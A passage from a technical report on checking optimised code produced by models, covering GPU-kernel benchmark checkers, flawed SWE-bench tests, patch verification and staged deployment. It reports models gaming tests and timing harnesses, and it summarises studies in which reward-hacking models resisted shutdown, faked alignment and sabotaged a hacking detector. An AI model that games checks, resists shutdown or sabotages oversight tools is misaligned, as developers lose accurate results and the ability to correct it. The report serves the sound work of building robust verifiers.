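| Standard tolerance | 1,805 of 2,467 (73.2%) | 0 of 1,882 |
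| Tolerance fitted to each operation | 2,034 of 2,467 (82.4%) | 20 of 1,882 (1.1%) |

The perfect score in the first row comes from only 24 kernels, which Sarkar assembled for the purpose. In *Measuring the Checker* (2026), a reconstruction of a random-testing method made 107 false rejections, probably because extreme inputs magnify rounding differences between correct programs. The same study found that KernelBench-Verified, a stricter version of the benchmark, improved detection by 4.0 percentage points with hidden input distributions and by 4.5 with a tighter tolerance. But some of the hidden inputs are just the usual values multiplied by a constant, so they cannot expose an error that depends on the size of the input.

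Language models can also judge the code directly. Lange, Sun and colleagues used three such judges to filter kernels before testing them on a GPU. The judge of numerical correctness was right about 73% of a set of 30 kernels, half of which were incorrect. If its mistakes were evenly divided between the two halves, it accepted 27% of the incorrect kernels and rejected 27% of the correct ones. That accuracy is high enough to save time before a proper test, but too low to decide a reward. Deliberate cheating is easier to detect than subtle errors. In Gabor and colleagues' tests of coding agents, a language-model judge was effective at detecting clear cases of cheating.

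Even with a good judge, the average speedup can be misleading. Suppose 145 of 1,000 submissions cheat, and a judge catches 90% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. About 14 cheating programs and 812 honest ones remain. If the honest programs have a speedup of 1.5 and the cheating ones appear to have a speedup of 50, the average is about 2.3. The cheating programs are fewer than 2% of those accepted, but they raise the average by more than half.

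Physical limits can be used to identify some of these survivors. The previous section's example considered only the time needed to move data, but Lin and colleagues also calculate the time needed for arithmetic and use the longer of the two. For one of their tasks, moving the data would take about 0.016 milliseconds but the arithmetic takes 0.06, so any runtime below 0.06 milliseconds needs an explanation.

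This test can miss many plausible but false times. If the reference takes 6 milliseconds, a program that falsely reports 0.6 milliseconds appears ten times faster than the reference, and its reported time is still ten times the limit. The limit can also be wrong because it depends on the sizes of the inputs and not their values, so a kernel might legitimately beat it by exploiting repeated data. Lin and colleagues, who derived the limit, therefore treat a time below it as a reason to investigate.

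A developer who used their score as a reward would have to do the same. Their score is

(baseline time − limit) ÷ (candidate time + baseline time − 2 × limit)

If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline is 100, a kernel that reaches the limit scores 1. A kernel that uses an exploit to lower its measured time to 10 microseconds scores 5. Unless the harness withholds the reward until someone has investigated, the highest rewards go to kernels with impossible times.

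Harnesses also produce false results when no learner is exploiting them. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) lists ten measurement errors in 19 experiments. One made it look as if every kernel had cheated, when the harness had tested nothing. Another gave the candidate different random weights from the reference. Two hid real results, including three speedups. The researchers found four of the ten errors by running a known-good kernel through the whole process. Shah and Shrestha also test with 19 deliberately broken kernels, which their verifier must reject. Developers can easily repeat both tests whenever they change the harness.

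### Does patching the exploits ever end?

Changes to the harness might stop learners from exploiting the clock, because a candidate program needs only inputs from the harness, somewhere to put its output, and time on the GPU. A developer can run the clock in a separate process, wait for all GPU work to finish, and check the outputs of the timed runs on inputs the candidate has not seen. Each change removes a whole class of exploits. For example, if the harness checks every timed output on a fresh input, a saved answer will be wrong no matter where the program stored it.

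Fixing known loopholes has not reliably prevented new exploits so far. Lin and colleagues still find new ones occasionally, so a person reviews every program before it can become a new baseline. Some submissions contained machine code disguised as text, which a reviewer of the source code could not read. After its repairs, Sakana claimed only to have eliminated "many" of the loopholes. A learner can also search for ways around a patch, as Ma and colleagues' Dafny model did after a penalty.

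Patching the output check one error at a time is unlikely to end, because any untested input may hide another error. A proof of equivalence would avoid this, and formal methods already work for some GPU code. *SentryWard* (2026) reports an automatic verifier that proved 105 of 189 kernel configurations correct and flagged 64 for possible errors, some of which developers have since confirmed and fixed in widely used libraries. The verifier also found two configurations that gave wrong results, could not handle 17, and ran out of time or memory on one.

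The developer has to decide which solutions to reward. A user who only wants a fast program may be happy if it calls a good library, but the same program is an exploit if training is meant to teach the model to write kernels. Tests can't settle whether to allow library calls or lower precision. Writing these decisions into the specification helps, although the specification can also have loopholes.

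### Can cheating on code lead to wider misbehaviour?

Capable models also exploit tests outside kernel benchmarks. METR reported high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering tasks, especially by OpenAI's o3. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* focuses on the most hackable of these tasks, in which the model must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. These results show that models cheat on tasks that are easy to exploit, but not whether rewarding a model for cheating changes how it behaves elsewhere.

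*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of mostly harmless cheating, such as code written only to pass the given tests. The models then cheated on new kinds of task. GPT-4.1 also gave some harmful answers and, in test scenarios, tried to avoid being shut down. However, the models learned to cheat by imitating examples, not by discovering exploits through a reward.

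In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic's researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be exploited. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to its reward, cooperating with malicious requests and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

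The researchers made cheating much more likely than it would normally be by choosing tasks that were easy to cheat on and telling the model about the exploits. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The studies of GPU kernels did not test for such effects, so they provide no evidence that a model that learns to manipulate timing measurements will also sabotage its developers' work.

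Attempts to prevent the effect suggest that it depends partly on how the model interprets the cheating. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated on almost every task. This instruction doesn't make the code correct, so a developer who wants working programs still has to fix the harness.

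## What can be checked when the learned code is part of a large system?

Most code that developers want to speed up belongs to a larger program, and the usual verifier is that program's own test suite. Such suites accept many wrong patches and reject some correct ones. A developer can do better by letting the learner change only a small component, comparing the old and new code on real inputs, and releasing the new code gradually. Some of these checks take little enough compute to supply a reward during training, but those that need live traffic happen too late to be used that way.

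### What changes in a large program

A sorting routine can be specified in one line, but in a large program the required behaviour is spread over tests, documents and the code that calls a function. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a Python library for building websites. The task is to change escape(), which converts characters such as "<" into codes that are safe on a web page. The developers' tests check only what escape() returns. Another function, urlize(), relies on that output and needs a matching change, but a patch that leaves urlize() alone passes every test.

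Behaviour also depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a function looks up a customer's balance in a database, and a learner speeds it up by storing each answer. The first lookup is right, but the stored answer is wrong after the customer's next payment. To find the error, a test has to look up the balance, change it and look it up again. With ten possible operations, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. Tests also have to check effects outside the program, because a function that charges a card twice may return the same value as one that charges it once.

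Finally, building and testing a large program can take minutes. At ten minutes per candidate, AlphaDev's 12 million programs would have taken 228 years to build and test on one machine.

### Tests that reject correct patches

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a description of a problem and the project's code from before the developers fixed it. The hidden tests come from the project. Some fail on the old code and must pass after the fix, and the others must keep passing.

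OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% had serious flaws:

- In 35.5%, the tests require a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
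- In 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. One description covers a single bug, but the tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% have various other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 59.4% represents 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. In a small check for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed rejected patches for 27 tasks and found that the tests had rejected valid patches for only one task.

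Flawed tests can also reward memorization. All the models that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model that remembers the name get_annotation can pass a test that a model working out its own fix would fail, so training on that test would reinforce recall. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

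OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. Coding agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

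The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10% of the benchmark must be broken tasks that this model passed. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, since the engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

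Sometimes code must contain a bug to pass a test. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an informal, Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks, describes a task involving an "is not one of" operator. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test passes only if it returns false. The project's developers had made the same mistake and corrected it only later.

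A speed reward avoids many of these false rejections. The existing program passes its own tests, so a replacement that behaves identically should pass too, unless the tests depend on internal details such as the name of a helper function. Wrong patches that pass the tests are still a problem.

### Wrong patches that pass

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) retested 11,041 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, all written by 30 leading agents. It used language models to write additional tests, some aimed at code that the original tests never ran and others at catching plausible but wrong patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.78%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. In one Django task, a program must convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches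 without the conversion passed.

Some of the 2,184 rejections may be mistakes. Yu and colleagues checked that the developers' own patch passed the new tests, and they loosened tests that rejected patches which language models judged equivalent to it. A test could still reject a correct patch that works in an unusual way.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its patches passed the tests on 85.0% of the same 500 tasks. For each passing patch, a language model tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the developers' patch would pass. After this search, 58.2% of tasks still counted as solved, so 32% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' version in at least one case. Some differences may be legitimate, because a problem description can leave details open, but the search will also have missed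 some errors.

METR's study measured whether maintainers would accept a patch, which depends on more than correctness. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches they reviewed, although the projects had originally accepted all of them. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or failed to solve the problem, while others were just badly written. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion may be different now.

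### Can a model write the missing specification?

Ma, Mikek and colleagues wrote a formal specification for each of the 500 tasks. When Opus 4.8 received the specification and a verifier, its patches passed the hidden tests on an average of 95.1% of tasks, up from 85.0%. Part of the gain came from information about which functions to change, which alone raised the rate to 88.2%.

When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Language models reviewed these specifications and accepted only 56% of them. Most of the rejected ones described some functions correctly but left out some of the behaviour the task required.

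An optimiser can use the existing code as its specification, but only for behaviour that is covered when the old and new code are compared. If the comparison covers only a function's return values, for example, the new code can still corrupt a saved file.

### Measuring speed in real projects

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 102 tasks from ten projects. Each task is based on a change that an expert made to speed up the code. An agent receives the old code and a performance test. Its patch succeeds if the outputs pass the correctness checks and the new code runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's.

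Most tasks have several performance tests, and GSO combines their speedups with a harmonic mean, which is the number of tests divided by the sum of 1/speedup. If one test becomes ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster, the geometric mean is 10 but the harmonic mean is 0.2, so an agent can't make up for a large slowdown on one test with a large gain on another. In the original 2025 study, every model succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks at the first attempt.

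GSO's developers later added a detector for reward hacking. For each patch that passes, the detector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and written criteria. It runs GPT-5 several times to classify the agent's patch as a hack or not, and takes the majority result. The developers tuned the detector by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand.

Across all the attempts, it labelled about 30% as hacks on average. The correctness tests caught some of these, but hacks that passed the tests made up 18% of attempts. Only 1–5% also met the 95% speed threshold, because most of the tricks gained too little speed. The threshold would offer less protection in training, where a learner would be rewarded for finding the hacks that do meet it.

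Two of the hacks show how a patch can pass tests and still break a program. In one task, the code can copy rows of data much faster if the row numbers are consecutive. Claude Sonnet 4.5's patch checked only the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes this check, so the program returns row 3 instead of row 7. In another task, a Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a library for checking data, by deleting untested code that lets users save certain objects.

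*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) has 498 tasks from nine Python projects. It uses each project's own tests to check correctness and a separate workload to measure speed. For each task, it selects tests that cover the code the expert changed. This saves time, but an agent may edit different code and break something those tests do not cover.

A patch's score is its speedup divided by the expert's. If it fails a test, it gets roughly the score for leaving the code unchanged. When the expert's speedup is 5, a failed patch scores about 0.2, while a correct patch with a speedup of 0.9, which makes the code slightly slower, scores 0.18. This does little harm in a benchmark, but a developer who used the score as a reward would have to lower it for failed patches.

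In the 2026 version of the paper, Claude 4.5 Opus has the highest overall score, 0.225, and GPT-5 is second with 0.157. The results do not include newer models such as Opus 4.8. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so it depends heavily on the worst tasks. An agent that matched the expert on nine tasks but made no improvement on a tenth, where the expert achieved a speedup of 50, would score only 0.17.

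### Limiting what the learner can change

A developer can limit a learner to one component with a stated interface, which specifies what the component receives, what it must return and what else it may read or change. Ye and colleagues point out that a proof then has to cover only the functions that other code can call. The learner can freely change helper functions inside the component. If it changes a data format that other code can see, the proof must relate the old format to the new one instead of requiring equality.

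Such a proof usually relies on assumptions about code outside the component. In one SWE-Proof task, a plotting library must calculate a box that fits tightly around a set of points. The proof assumes that another function returns all the points in order. Ma, Mikek and colleagues test each assumption by running the real function on many inputs, and reject it if they find a single counterexample. They also translate the Python code into a language that their verifier can check, and compare the two versions on at least 100,000 inputs. The proof covers every input to the translated component, but only tests support the assumptions and the translation.

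A well-chosen interface can also limit the harm from wrong answers. AlphaEvolve wrote a function that helps choose which machine in Google's data centres should run each job. According to Novikov and colleagues, the function only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found suitable, so even a bad ranking leads to a valid choice. But a bad ranking can waste capacity, so they scored candidate functions in a simulator based on past workloads. Before Google deployed the chosen function across its data centres, they tested it on recent workloads that were not used to develop it. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator, and the function recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

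AlphaEvolve's other code could produce wrong results, so it needed different checks. For a GPU routine, the harness compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. When AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, the chip's designers checked that the new circuit was correct.

### Using real traffic

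**Replaying recorded inputs.** A service can record real requests, run a candidate on them later, and compare the candidate's answers with the old code's. The harness has to restore the database and clock to their earlier state and block outside effects such as payments. If a candidate passes on a million randomly chosen requests, the bound for a single program puts its failure rate below three in a million for similar traffic. The bound doesn't cover kinds of requests missing from the recording, such as those that arrive only at the end of the year. The recording also has no response to return if the new code sends another service a request that the old code never sent.

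A service can run the old and new versions side by side, sending live requests to both but returning only the old version's answers. This tests the new code on current data and under real load, and can reveal problems that take days to appear, such as a gradual increase in memory use. It roughly doubles the computation for the requests it covers. When comparing answers, the developer has to ignore harmless differences, such as timestamps, without ignoring real errors.

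A developer can **release the new version in stages**, first sending it perhaps 1% of requests and switching back to the old version if failures or delays increase. This limits the damage from an error but does not show that the code is correct. If a service handles a billion requests a day, 1% is 10 million, so a version that fails on one request in 100,000 fails about 100 times on the first day. Monitoring may detect crashes but can easily miss plausible wrong answers, and switching back does not repair data that the new version has already damaged.

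Keeping the old code as a fallback protects users only when something, such as a checker or a time limit, detects that the new code has failed. The developer also has to make sure the old code can read anything the new code has written.

### A plan for a compression routine

Suppose a storage service compresses and then saves 100 million one-megabyte blocks of data a day. The current compressor takes 10 milliseconds of processor time per block, and the decompressor takes 2. The developer wants a learner to write a faster compressor.

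The developer keeps the existing decompressor and requires, for every block,

decompress(compress(block)) = block

The compressed block must also be at most 1% larger than the current compressor's version. Without this limit, the fastest program might store every block uncompressed, which many compression formats allow.

These requirements make each answer easy to check. The service can decompress the new version and compare it with the original block before discarding the original. If they differ, it uses the old compressor. The check adds 2 milliseconds, so a candidate that takes 6 milliseconds takes 8 in total, and its reward is a speedup of 10/8, or 1.25. A candidate that fails any test gets a reward of 0.

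The harness should give the candidate a copy of the block so that the candidate cannot change the original. Otherwise the candidate could overwrite the original with zeros and compress those, which is very fast. The decompressed zeros would match the overwritten block, but the user's data would be lost.

The table shows a possible plan, where a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour.

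| Stage | Cost | Errors it can miss | Use in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test 1,000 blocks, including empty, repetitive and random ones | 8 seconds per candidate | Failures on rare blocks | Every candidate |
| 2. Time 1,000 blocks five times on an isolated machine | 40 seconds per candidate | Slowdowns on other processors or under load | Candidates that pass stage 1 |
| 3. Replay a million recorded blocks | 2.2 core-hours per candidate | Failures on new kinds of data | Occasional checks of the best candidates |
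| 4. Prove that every block decompresses correctly | Perhaps hours or days of an agent's work | Faults in the translation, compiler or hardware | Usually too slow |
| 5. Run both compressors on 1% of live blocks for a week | 2.2 core-hours a day for the new one and its check | Rare failures and effects on code that reads the saved blocks | Too late |
| 6. Save the new compressor's output for 1% of blocks, then 10%, then all | Monitoring and temporary second copies | Damage that monitoring does not detect | Too late |
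| 7. Check every block permanently, with the old compressor as a fallback | 56 core-hours a day | Damage after the check | Include its cost in the speedup |

Replay is too slow to use on every candidate. Testing 100,000 candidates in stage 1 would take one core about nine days, but replaying a million blocks for each would take 25 years. The developer could instead replay the blocks only for a shortlist of 20. If the blocks are a random sample not used in training, the developer can be 95% confident that any candidate that passes has a failure rate below about six in a million. At 100 million blocks a day, that could still mean 600 failures daily, so the service needs the permanent check.

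The permanent check uses half of the 111 core-hours a day that the faster compressor saves. A proof that the compressor is correct could justify removing the check. Such a proof may be feasible, since Ye and colleagues cite a verified library for DEFLATE, a common compression format. But the check is probably worth keeping for data that users can't replace, because it can also catch compiler and hardware faults.

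Keeping the old decompressor also lets the service switch back safely, because it can still read every block that the new compressor wrote correctly. If the learner had changed the storage format too, switching back could leave those blocks unreadable. During the 1% stage, the service could keep a second copy of each block, compressed with the old compressor, for 30 days. If blocks compress to half their size, these copies take 15 terabytes.

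Some errors may still appear only after release. Suppose a backup program finds duplicate blocks by comparing their compressed versions. The new compressor produces different bytes for the same data, so the backup program treats a block as new even if it already has a copy from the old compressor. All the tests and the proof would miss this, because every block decompresses correctly. Running both versions side by side would miss it too, because the service saves only the old compressor's output. At the 1% stage, the developer might notice the backups growing and stop the release.

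That discovery cannot change the rewards the learner has already received, but the developer can add the backup program's requirement to the specification for the next round of training. Any block that fails in stages 3 to 7 can also become a stage 1 test, as long as the next round replays newly recorded blocks.
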